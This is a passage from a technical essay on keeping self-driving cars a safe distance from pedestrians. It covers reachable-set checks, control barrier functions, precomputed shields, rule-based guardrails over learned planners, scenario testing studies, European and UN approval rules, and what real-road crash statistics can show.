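At 50 km/h, the check could therefore force the car to brake for a pedestrian standing up to 4.2 m to the side of its path. That distance includes nearly everyone on the pavement of an ordinary street. A developer can shrink the set of positions the check treats as reachable by assuming that people on the pavement stay there, or that someone walking along the kerb cannot turn at once. Each assumption lets the car drive faster but removes protection from anyone who breaks it.

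Such a check might have prevented the fatal Uber collision in Tempe, because a reachable set can be computed without classifying the object. If the check had allowed any unidentified object to move at 1.5 m/s in any direction, the object could have moved more than 5 m during the 3.8 s the SUV needed to stop. The woman was closer to the SUV's path than that, so the check would have triggered braking while the SUV could still stop. It would also make a car brake for bins and signposts near the kerb whenever the software failed to recognise them, which is presumably why few developers would accept it in this form.

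### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns the remaining safety margin into a single number, h, and limits how quickly it may fall. The developer defines h so that it is positive while the car has room to spare and zero when it must brake fully. Every command then has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to level off. The probabilistic method of Wang and colleagues for hidden pedestrians uses the same inequality, with h as the amount by which the probability of a safe pass exceeds the target.

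For a pedestrian standing in the car's path, a suitable choice is

h = d − 1 − v²/(2b)

Here d is the clearance that will remain when the command takes effect, 0.5 s from now, v is the car's speed then, and b is its braking. The 1 preserves the 1 m rule. If u is the car's acceleration, h changes at a rate of −v − (v/b) × u, so the inequality becomes

u ≤ b × (α × h/v − 1)

The table gives the result for a car that has been holding 50 km/h, with α set to 1 per second.

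| Clearance now | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 16 m | 0.9 m/s² |
| 35 m | 11 m | −1.3 m/s² |
| 30 m | 6 m | −3.4 m/s² |
| 24 m | 0 m | −6.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | −9 m | −9.9 m/s² |

If the planner proposes to slow at 1 m/s² from a clearance of 30 m, the software changes the command to 3.4 m/s², the permitted value closest to the proposal. At 15 m the car would need to slow at 9.9 m/s², which is more than the brakes in this example can deliver, so no command passes the check. Braking starts at a clearance of about 38 m. With α set to 3, it would start at 29 m and be harsher.

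The inequality is useless if h is badly chosen. Suppose a developer applies the 1 m rule directly by setting h to the current clearance minus 1 m. With α at 1, the speed limit in metres per second is then the clearance in metres minus 1. At a clearance of 15 m the limit is 14 m/s, so a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) passes the check. To keep passing, it would have to slow at about 14 m/s² almost immediately, which is more than twice what its brakes can do.

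The formula above is also limited to people already in the path. For someone at the kerb, the developer needs another function that allows for that person stepping out. Every extra pedestrian adds an inequality, and two inequalities can conflict, for example if one requires the car to move left and the other right.

### Shields computed in advance

A shield does most of the calculation before the drive. Developers divide the possible situations into a finite list, such as "car 40 m from the crossing at 10 m/s, pedestrian 6 m from it", and treat driving as a game in which the car chooses an action and the pedestrian then makes the worst possible move. The software marks the unsafe situations, then marks every situation from which the pedestrian can force the car into a marked one, repeating this second step until it finds no more. The 15 m situation would therefore be marked before the drive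 began.

While the car is driving, the shield looks up the current situation and passes on the planner's action if that action leads only to unmarked situations. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that does. It can choose the replacement that leaves the most steps before any unsafe situation could occur.

In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues extended the method to handle late sensor data. If the software's information about a pedestrian is half a second old, she may have moved, so the shield has to choose an action that is safe wherever she could be now. They tested this in the CARLA simulator, with its standard driving software altered to drive recklessly.

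In the pedestrian test, the model advanced in steps of 0.5 s, and a pedestrian could move 1 m in any direction per step. The car could accelerate, brake or coast. A situation counted as unsafe if the car was travelling faster than 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) within 5 m of a pedestrian still ahead of it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues built shields for delays of up to three steps, or 1.5 s.

| Delay | How far she may have moved unseen | Time to compute the shield |
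|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 9 s |
| 1.0 s | 2 m | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 3 m | 119 s |

With longer delays, the shields began braking earlier, and the car never entered an unsafe situation. It did sometimes reach situations for which the shield had no action, because the model rounds positions and speeds. The safety result also depends on two choices that help the shield. The model assumes braking of only 2 m/s², so it allows 48 m to stop from 50 km/h, where 16 m would be enough at 6 m/s². The extra distance leaves a large margin for rounding errors. The definition of "unsafe" also excludes contact at up to 7.2 km/h, so the car could have touched someone at low speed without this being counted as unsafe.

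Delay also makes a shield more restrictive. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, reports a simpler simulation in which a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it. With the shield that maximised the number of steps to danger, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 without delay to 26.8 with a delay of three steps. The shield intervened 122 times per game, up from 91.

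Cano Córdoba considers the method not ready for today's vehicles. The shields assume that everyone will behave in the worst possible way, and their behaviour is undefined if the real street differs from the model. He therefore designed a probabilistic shield for a car that parks itself, which intervenes only when the chance of avoiding a collision falls too low. It models adults, elderly people and children separately, but it rounds positions to the nearest 2 m, which can shift a pedestrian by up to a metre along each axis. The model includes uncertainty to compensate, but such a coarse grid is unsuited to enforcing a 1 m clearance by itself.

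This design uses a separate shield for each pedestrian and permits only actions that all the shields allow. In theory, one shield could allow only braking while another allows only acceleration. Cano Córdoba did not encounter this conflict in his experiments, since braking hard at parking speeds is usually safe for everyone.

### A small vehicle that stops when no plan passes

Morales and Ferreri (2026) built a check of this kind for single-seat electric vehicles that travel indoors in pairs, described in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*. The planner learned its preferences from 409 minutes of human driving, but these cannot override the check. A candidate plan passes only if its first half-second keeps the vehicle's whole body clear of obstacles and the vehicle can then brake to a stop without contact. The braking calculation includes the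 measured delay, so the planner becomes more cautious when it falls behind.

If no candidate passes, the vehicle stops, whereas some planners relax their rules when constraints conflict and pick the least bad candidate. After half a second without moving, it reverses along the path it has just driven, since that path was free. It also keeps objects in memory for 30 s after its laser last detected them. Cruise's car lacked this precaution when it lost track of the woman in San Francisco.

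In 48 simulated runs, no vehicle hit a wall or a traffic cone. Two runs ended with a vehicle stopped, waiting for its partner to reverse out of a blocked corner. The simulation contained no pedestrians, and 48 runs without contact are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6% of runs. The vehicles also drove no faster than about 4.5 km/h, so they needed little room to stop. A car at 50 km/h can fall back on stopping only if its earlier checks kept 23 m free.

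The faults Morales and Ferreri found are more useful to a car developer than the clean result. One version of the check looked only at the obstacle points nearest the vehicle's centre and reported clearance for a vehicle already inside a wall. Another version planned from position data a quarter of a second old, which caused every late stop they traced. Their fix delayed the obstacle data instead. The check then worked as written, but its map was missing cones that had never reached the planner, and vehicles drove into them.

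### What the guarantees depend on

All these methods can guarantee safety only if their assumptions hold. In each row of the table, a check has allowed a car travelling at 50 km/h to drive up to the point where it must brake, but one assumption is false. In the first row, the pedestrian starts 4.2 m to the side of the car's path and about 17 m ahead of the car. In the other rows, she is standing in the path, 23 m ahead of the car.

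| Assumption | What happens instead | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| She moves at no more than 1.5 m/s | She runs at 3 m/s | 30 km/h |
| The car brakes at 6 m/s² | It brakes at 5 m/s² | 20 km/h |
| The position data are current | They are 0.25 s old | 23 km/h |
| The software has detected her | It never detects her | 50 km/h |

A developer can reduce the first three errors by assuming a faster pedestrian, weaker brakes and older data, but the car will then drive more slowly. The pedestrian's speed is the hardest assumption to settle. Wang and colleagues assumed 1 m/s, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues effectively assumed 2 m/s, both of which are too low for a running child. Braking is easier to settle because the developer can measure it and the car can update the value when it rains.

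No choice of speed or braking protects someone the software hasn't detected. For ordinary uncertainty about a detected pedestrian's position and speed, the Safety Force Field assumes the pedestrian is as close, and approaching as fast, as the confidence intervals allow. For missed or misclassified people, Nistér and colleagues propose running the whole calculation on three separate perception systems and permitting only the commands that a majority allows.

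A majority vote among three systems works well if they fail independently. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000, at least two of them miss the same person about three times in a million. But if one person in 10,000 is invisible to all three, perhaps because of heavy rain or a dark coat at night, that adds 100 misses per million, more than thirty times as many as independent failures would cause. The vote can also miss a pedestrian whom one system has detected, because the other two outvote it.

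### Rule-based checks over learned planners

Developers of self-driving cars increasingly train one large model to turn sensor data into a trajectory, then add a separate check on its output. The usual reason is that even the best AI models still hallucinate, as Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent" validation layer that monitors every proposed trajectory and tests it against hard physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says that it draws on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, so it is not purely a set of written rules. Waymo does not explain which decisions come from fixed limits and which from learning. Any learned judgement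 of collision risk needs testing much like the planner itself.

NVIDIA is more explicit about using rules. Its 2026 post on Halos, its safety system for vehicles, describes guardrails made of "deterministic, rule-based functions", including automatic emergency braking. A product brief (NVIDIA, 2025) shows the wider system, in which a conventional system with its own perception, prediction and planning accompanies the learned model. The car follows either a validated plan from the model or a fallback plan. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also pairs the company's Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", but does not describe them.

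Emergency braking is a weaker safeguard than checking every plan, because it reacts only once the danger exists. If it triggers at a time to collision of 1.5 s, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 20.8 m from the pedestrian but needs 23 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at 18 km/h. This is much better than a collision at 50 km/h, but a check on the plan would have made the car brake about 2 m earlier.

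Waymo's posts and NVIDIA's product brief don't give the pedestrian speed, braking rate or minimum distance that the checks assume, or how often the checks reject a plan. NVIDIA published the reasoning behind the Safety Force Field in detail in 2019, but the newer documents don't say whether Halos uses it. A regulator could not tell from these documents whether the plan in the 15 m example would pass the checks.

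### Shared sensors and shared mistakes

A check that runs its own code on its own computer may still use the planner's list of pedestrians. If so, it will catch a plan that would drive the car toward someone on the list, but not toward someone the perception software missed.

Waymo's documents suggest that its check shares at least some of the planner's perception. In its 2025 account of its software, Waymo says the component that generates trajectories from the fused sensor data also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer has no other source of information, it will also miss any pedestrian missing from the fused data. Waymo doesn't say whether the layer has another source, so "independent" may describe only the software that judges the trajectory, not the data it uses.

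NVIDIA's guardrails have their own perception software, which is better if that software works differently from the learned model. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car, NVIDIA claims that a parallel "classical safety stack" provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Redundancy in sensing could mean separate cameras and radars, or two programs that read the same ones. Two programs can correct each other's mistakes in interpreting an image, but neither can detect a pedestrian if mud blocks the view of the only camera facing her.

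NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* recommends guardrails around generative AI and separately requires that failures to detect a pedestrian in the car's path be rare. Both are necessary, because a guardrail that shares the planner's detector will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. A developer can look for this weakness in simulation by deleting a pedestrian from the planner's list and seeing whether the check still rejects the plan. The simulator has to test for collisions using the pedestrian's true position, because a car that has lost track of her will not record hitting her.

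## Testing whether the margin prevents harm

A tester has to find out whether the car obeys the 1 m rule and whether obeying it keeps people safe. Driving records can be used to answer the first question if the tester measures clearance from each pedestrian's true position, not the position the software recorded, but they aren't enough to answer the second. The car that passed a pedestrian at 50 km/h with 1 m to spare obeyed the rule until she stepped out, and then hit her at 46 km/h. A car that passes someone at 3 km/h with 0.9 m to spare breaks the rule but poses little danger.

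### Varying the pedestrian

In a scenario test, the tester repeats an encounter many times, in simulation or on a closed track, varying the pedestrian's speed, her starting position or the moment she comes into view. The table shows four versions for a car at 30 km/h, calculated with the base values. In each, the car plans to keep at least 1 m away from her until it can detect her moving towards its path, and it reaches her just as she enters the path.

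| Pedestrian | Distance from the path when the car first sees her moving | Time until she is in the path | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult walking at 1.5 m/s | 3 m | 2.0 s | none |
| Adult walking at 1.5 m/s | 1 m | 0.67 s | 26 km/h |
| Child running at 3 m/s | 3 m | 1.0 s | 19 km/h |
| Child running at 3 m/s | 1 m | 0.33 s | 30 km/h |

A tester who used only the walking adult in plain view would report that the car is safe at 30 km/h.

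The car's starting position along the road also matters. The car hits the adult in the second row only if it is between about 5.5 and 10 m short of her when she appears. At 10 km/h this range is only 26 cm long, so a series of tests with starting positions a metre apart has about a one in four chance of including a collision.

### An assessment with two pedestrian tests

In an October 2026 assessment, Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that is popular with researchers. They defined 14 driving skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, and simulated 783 cases three times each. The software failed a skill if any run included a collision, and it passed six of the 14.

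Two of the skills involved pedestrians, who crossed either at a crosswalk or away from one. The car approached at 18 km/h. Liu and colleagues varied the pedestrian's speed and how far ahead of the car she started to cross, but not whether the car could see her. They graded each case by how hard the car would need to brake, and left out cases that were trivial (less than 0.33 m/s²) or infeasible (more than 7.06 m/s²).

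| | At a crosswalk | Away from a crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 150 | 99 |
| Collisions | 0 | 78 |
| Delay before the car braked | 0.6–1.5 s | 1.0–3.1 s |

Away from the crosswalk, the car hit the pedestrian in 21 of the 27 easiest runs, where braking at less than 2 m/s² would have prevented the collision. All 78 runs that ended in a collision began with the car at least 6.6 m from where she crossed. With the base values, a car can stop from 18 km/h in 4.6 m.

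The 79% collision rate understates how often the software failed to give way to the pedestrian. The car gave way in only six of the 99 runs. In the other 15 runs without a collision, it got past before she reached its path. In some of these, it began to brake only when its front was more than 3 m beyond the edge of the area where their paths crossed.

A developer who had tested only crosswalks would have concluded that the software handles pedestrians well. The software seems to rely on the crosswalk to recognise that someone is about to enter the car's path, although Liu and colleagues treated it as a black box and did not trace the cause. A car that obeys a rule to yield at crosswalks can still be very dangerous to someone who crosses 20 m further along.

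### What a pass can hide

Liu and colleagues also placed each run without a collision in one of five categories, from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative". On their scale for sideways distance, anything below 0.9 m is aggressive and 0.9 to 1.5 m is "assertive", so a car that leaves exactly 1 m is in the second least cautious category.

All 150 crosswalk runs passed, but they varied a lot. In 99, the car either entered the crossing area at least 5 s after the pedestrian had left it (a post-encroachment time, or PET, of at least 5 s) or had not entered by the end of the test. A passenger would find such runs tedious. In six, the car entered less than a second after the pedestrian had left, so a pedestrian who stumbled might be hurt.

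The measures need checking. In the run with the smallest clearance, the car is reported to have stayed at least 4.48 m from the crossing area while the pedestrian was in it, and to have entered the area 0.6 s after she left. At 18 km/h, a car covers 3 m in that time, so the two figures cannot refer to the same area.

Averages can hide late braking. In 36 runs, the software turned right across the path of another vehicle and collided with it. Its average braking in those runs was close to what the situation required, but it braked gently at first and typically lost 61% of its speed in the last second.

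### One crash every 330 miles

Liu and colleagues estimated a crash rate by having the software drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated town. Dangerous moves by other drivers are so rare that ordinary simulated traffic would take far too long to produce enough crashes, so the researchers made these moves more common and corrected for this afterwards. For example, if a tester makes drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as they really do, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

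The estimate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. But all the crash types in the results are collisions between vehicles, so the figure is weak evidence about the risk to pedestrians. The simulator also gave the software the true position of everything around it, and a car that had to rely on sensors could do worse. The result also does not apply to commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match a system such as Waymo's.

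They also drove a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 on a test track, where a robotic platform moved a child dummy across the road. The car approached at 32 km/h and avoided the dummy in all five cases. The trial shows that such tests are practical, but it doesn't show that the car is safe, because five successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

### Two centimetres between the worst score and the best

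A tiny change in a car's planned path can reverse the result of a collision test. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took a collision from a crash dataset and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps, up to 6 m. A score based on time to collision (TTC) fell from 1, the worst value, to 0 between two paths only 0.02 m apart.

The drop was so sudden because TTC was calculated from the paths the road users actually followed, whereas the usual version projects their present motion forwards. With the actual paths, the time until contact is finite if the road users' outlines overlap at some point and infinite if they don't, whether they miss by a centimetre or by 4 m.

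Luo and colleagues propose a graded score called FutureRisk. It starts from the time the car needs to deal with another road user:

time needed = reaction time + closing speed / available braking + an allowance for uncertainty

With the base values, a car approaching a stationary pedestrian at 50 km/h needs 0.5 + 13.9/6 = 2.8 s, plus the allowance. A learned model can adjust this time for the situation, but the typical adjusted time must stay between half and twice the calculated time. Another part of the model estimates how soon a critical event (a collision or an unusually hard evasive manoeuvre) will happen. The score is roughly the probability that this event happens within the needed time, with a further learned correction of limited size.

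The software then combines the scores for all road users near the car:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

Two pedestrians who each score 0.3 give a total of 0.51. A busy street therefore scores higher than an empty one even if the car drives equally well on both, so a tester can compare plans only in the same scene with the same pedestrians.

Luo and colleagues tested the score by checking how often it ranked a randomly chosen collision above a randomly chosen drive without one. FutureRisk did so 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for the best of the older measures and 53% for the RSS distances, which is barely better than chance.

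The score also distinguished between plans that would all pass a collision test. In one scene, a planner called VAD hit nobody during the 4 s test, but its distance to another road user fell from 57.8 m to 3.4 m and was still shrinking at about 4 m/s. At that rate, they would have collided 0.85 s later. The plan's FutureRisk score was 0.975, compared with an average of 0.383 for the same planner's other scenes.

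In the same scene, however, another planner's car collided after 0.6 s and scored 0.962, slightly below the near miss, so the score cannot be used to measure harm.

Luo and colleagues concede that graded risk has no agreed true value, so they could check the score only against indirect signs. One was how hard road users braked or swerved in drives without a collision. The score correlated weakly with this (0.28), and the RSS distances correlated more strongly (0.36). Calculating the score also requires knowing what everyone did next, so a planner cannot use it while driving. The comparison of planners covered at most 15 scenes per planner, and there are no separate results for pedestrians.

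In the sideways-shift experiment, FutureRisk changed by only 0.19 in total as the car's path moved from a collision to a wide miss. The score changed smoothly, by no more than 0.019 between neighbouring paths, but this is less impressive because it partly reflects how little the score changed overall. A developer could use the score to pick out drives that deserve a closer look, but a limit such as "R below 0.5" would have no clear meaning for a pedestrian.

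### Removing the pedestrian from the picture

A planner may keep its distance from a pedestrian because it detected her, or because its planned path was short anyway. Distance alone can't distinguish the two cases. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by editing the pedestrian out of real camera images and comparing the plans made with and without her in view. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image and in 8.5% of the edited ones.

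The study tested six published learned planners on 246 street scenes from Singapore. The recorded car was stationary in most of them, so the study also ran each scene as if the car were travelling at 4 m/s (14 km/h) and 8 m/s (29 km/h). This made 4,428 combinations of planner, scene and speed. In 787 of them, the plan made without the pedestrian came within 1 m of where she went, so the planner needed to react once she came into view.

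Yang and colleagues found avoidance in 15 cases, or 1.9%. They counted a reaction as avoidance if the plan shifted by at least half a metre on average and the shift increased the average clearance by at least half a metre. For every planner, the median change in clearance was 3 cm or less.

On another set of scenes, from Boston and Singapore, they counted how often plans made at 8 m/s would have hit the pedestrian. The table also compares each planner's planned driving distance with the human driver's.

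| Planner | Planned distance, human = 1 | Collisions with her in view | Collisions with her removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 9.9% | 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 32.1% | 29.8% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 40.5% | 36.6% |

DiffusionDrive has a low collision rate mainly because it plans to drive half as far as a person would. If a developer retrained it to drive farther, much of that apparent safety could disappear. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 would have hit the pedestrian equally often whether or not she appeared in its camera images, which is a good reason to check its plans with a separate system. Of the six planners, only DiffusionDriveV2 had a collision rate that fell by more than two percentage points when she was visible in its input. It is the only one that uses lidar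 as well as cameras.

Darkening the images to imitate night changed every planner's trajectory more than removing the pedestrian did. Three planners drove 12% to 37% faster in the dark and passed 0.24 to 0.47 m closer to the pedestrian, which in the worst case is almost half of a 1 m margin.

Common benchmark scores would not show any of this. One measures how far a plan deviates from the human driver's route, and removing the pedestrian changed this deviation by at most 7 cm. On another, the score used by the popular NAVSIM benchmark, AutoVLA ranked first across all 783 Singapore scenes but fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

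These results don't show that the planners would ignore 98% of pedestrians on a real street. Each made a single 2.5 s plan from recorded images, whereas a car on the road replans many times a second and could brake in a later plan. The added speeds may also have caused errors in the plans, since some of the planners use several successive images, and images from a stationary car don't match a stated speed of 8 m/s. The editing changed only the front camera's image, although AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 use several cameras. SimLingo had trained only on images from a simulator.

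Yang and colleagues also treated the car as a disc 2 m across, although it is about 4 m long, which makes the planners look better than they are. If the disc is centred on the car, it leaves out the front metre, and the true collision rates would be higher than reported.

The method takes few enough resources that a developer can repeat it whenever the planner changes. Yang and colleagues estimate that a few dozen images can show whether a planner drives unusually short distances or reacts to lighting. Testing whether it responds to danger takes hundreds of images in which it needs to react, and a random sample of city driving will contain few of those.

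### What European type approval demands

In Europe, a manufacturer needs type approval, an official confirmation that a model of vehicle meets the rules, before it can sell a fully automated car. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions. Its original 2022 text sets the following requirements for how the car handles people crossing in front of it.

| Situation | What the car must do |
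|---|---|
| A pedestrian in view crosses at up to 5 km/h, and the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h | Avoid a collision |
| A cyclist in view crosses at up to 15 km/h, and the car is travelling at up to 60 km/h | Avoid a collision |
| Someone crosses faster than that, and the car can no longer avoid a collision | It may reduce the severity instead, if the manufacturer can show that this is safer |
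| An obstacle hides the pedestrian or cyclist | Reduce the speed at impact by at least 20 km/h |
| A pedestrian crosses a motorway | Meet the conditions in UN Regulation 157, the UN's rules for automated lane keeping |

The European Union amended the annex containing these requirements in 2026.

The regulation also says how much warning the car needs before it has to avoid someone who moves into its lane, including pedestrians who may start to cross. The listed values for an ordinary car fit the formula

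TTC = v/(2 × 6) + 0.25 s

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 m/s² is the assumed braking. At 50 km/h this gives 1.41 s, or 19.6 m. With the base values, a car needs 23 m, so a car with a response time of 0.5 s would fail. The condition applies only if the person was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand.

The limit of 5 km/h is 1.4 m/s, so even the adult walking at 1.5 m/s in the worked examples is slightly too fast for the requirement to apply in full. A child running at 3 m/s is moving at more than twice the limit, so a manufacturer could pass the pedestrian test without knowing how its car responds when a child runs out. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and the European Cyclists' Federation wrote to the European Commission that the speeds in the draft were unrealistically low. In separate comments, ETSC objected that the draft's tests concentrated on other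 vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns.

The rule for hidden pedestrians sets a minimum reduction in speed but no maximum speed at impact. A car that brakes from 60 to 40 km/h before hitting someone meets the requirement, although Monfort and Mueller's formula gives an adult a 33% risk of serious injury at 40 km/h. By Waymo's account, its car in Santa Monica slowed from 27 km/h to just under 10 km/h before it hit the girl. That reduction of about 18 km/h would have failed the European rule, which doesn't apply in California, even though the impact was much slower.

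Slowing down before anyone appears also doesn't clearly count towards meeting the rule. With the base values, a car needs 1.4 s from the moment the pedestrian comes into view to lose 20 km/h, but an adult who walks out from behind a van 1 m from the car's path reaches that path in 0.67 s. For hidden pedestrians, a cap on impact speed, such as the 24 km/h derived from the injury curve, would be a better requirement because a car could meet it by approaching slowly.

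Manufacturers can use other values if they document them and show that the car remains free of unreasonable risk. They must support those values with data from vehicles in service. For overall safety, the regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible standard. That is 100 times the rate Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind, which was one per billion hours. Supporting even the European figure with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would need almost seven years to drive that many hours.

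### How much space is "sufficient"?

The draft of the European regulation also required cars to leave "sufficient space" to the vehicle in front and "sufficient time and space" for others when moving sideways, but it defined neither phrase. Elli and Weast (2021) objected in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* that developers could interpret these words in very different ways. For example, one manufacturer could decide that 1 m is sufficient at any speed, while another could make its cars slow down enough to stop for anyone who steps out, and both could claim to comply.

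Elli and Weast also criticised the draft's fixed TTC of 4 s for changing lanes and turning. This limit permits any gap between two cars travelling at the same speed, yet it can require too much room in slow traffic when their speeds differ. In the adopted text, the thresholds for turning and crossing depend on speed, and the other driver is assumed to react in 1.5 s and brake at 3 m/s². This is close to what Elli and Weast had asked for.

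They recommended using the RSS formulas to define "sufficient space". They worked for Intel, which stood to benefit if regulators adopted RSS because its subsidiary Mobileye had developed the model. They are still right that the wording is vague, but the formulas would not settle how much room to leave a pedestrian, because the sideways RSS distance ignores the car's forward speed.

Precise wording also has a drawback, because a manufacturer can design a car to meet the number and nothing more. A rule based on a pedestrian moving at 5 km/h is precise, but it doesn't cover most running children. A regulator could reduce both problems by setting a minimum test and requiring the manufacturer to publish the pedestrian speeds, braking and impact speeds it assumed.

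### The UN's global rules

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported at the time that the regulation should enter into force in about a month. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States supported it.

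The rules require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer must show through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads that the car poses no unreasonable risk. After sale, it must keep monitoring and reporting the car's performance. The car must also store safety-relevant data for the authorities.

Much of this evidence goes into a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the January 2026 draft relied on such a case instead of a single performance limit. This suits pedestrian margins, because 1 m can be ample at 5 km/h and far too little at 50 km/h. But the assessor has to notice if a manufacturer has tested only with adult pedestrians, or only at crosswalks. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but, in *First UN Global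 Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

### What crash rates on real roads can show

Once self-driving cars are in service, their operators can compare how often the cars injure pedestrians with how often human drivers do. Waymo researchers have made such comparisons for the company's own cars, including one by crash type that covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has the best data on where and how far its cars have driven, but it has an obvious interest in a favorable result.

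These comparisons require many miles of driving because pedestrian deaths and injuries are rare. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians were killed and 71,000 were injured, or roughly one death every 466 million miles and one injury every 46 million. At those rates, average human drivers would kill about 0.1 pedestrians and injure about one in 56.7 million miles. In 200 million miles, roughly the total that Waymo reported in 2026, they would kill about 0.4 and injure about four.

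A fleet that was no safer than average would therefore have about a 65% chance of driving 200 million miles without killing a pedestrian. It would need to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below average. Injuries are more common, so showing a lower injury rate takes fewer miles. If average drivers would have injured four people over the same distance and the fleet injured none, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

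Robotaxis mostly drive in cities, where there are more pedestrians than on the average American road, so the proper benchmark is higher than these national figures. It has to come from the same kinds of street, preferably at the same times of day, and count the same injuries. If the operator reports every bruise while human drivers leave many minor collisions unreported, the comparison makes the robotaxis look worse than they are.

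Even a fair comparison covers the whole system, including the sensors, speeds, choice of streets and several versions of the software. The injury rate could be low despite a poor clearance rule because the cars have so far driven cautiously enough to make up for it. If the operator then raised their speeds, the earlier miles would be of little use in estimating the new risk.

### When a corrected rule still fails

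American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. Waymo recalled its software because its cars could drive past such buses. NHTSA says most of the incidents it has identified happened after the recall.

This shows that the correction had not solved the problem, even though the company knew which rule its cars were breaking. It doesn't prove that the new software was worse than the old, because the fleet may have met more school buses after the recall, and people may have become more likely to report violations.

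Injury statistics would have been a poor way to discover that cars were passing stopped buses, because usually no child is crossing at that moment and nobody is hurt. Counting violations gives a much earlier warning, provided that the operator also counts the times its cars stopped correctly. Ten violations in 100 encounters with a stopped bus would be alarming, while ten in 100,000 would suggest a rare fault.

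Replaying the original incidents in a simulator is a sensible first test of a correction, but it only shows that the car now stops in those situations. The next bus may be on a wider road, facing the other way or half hidden by a truck. As with pedestrians missed at night, showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 separate encounters without a violation. Until the operator has recorded that many, it could keep its cars off streets where school buses stop during the hours when children are travelling.
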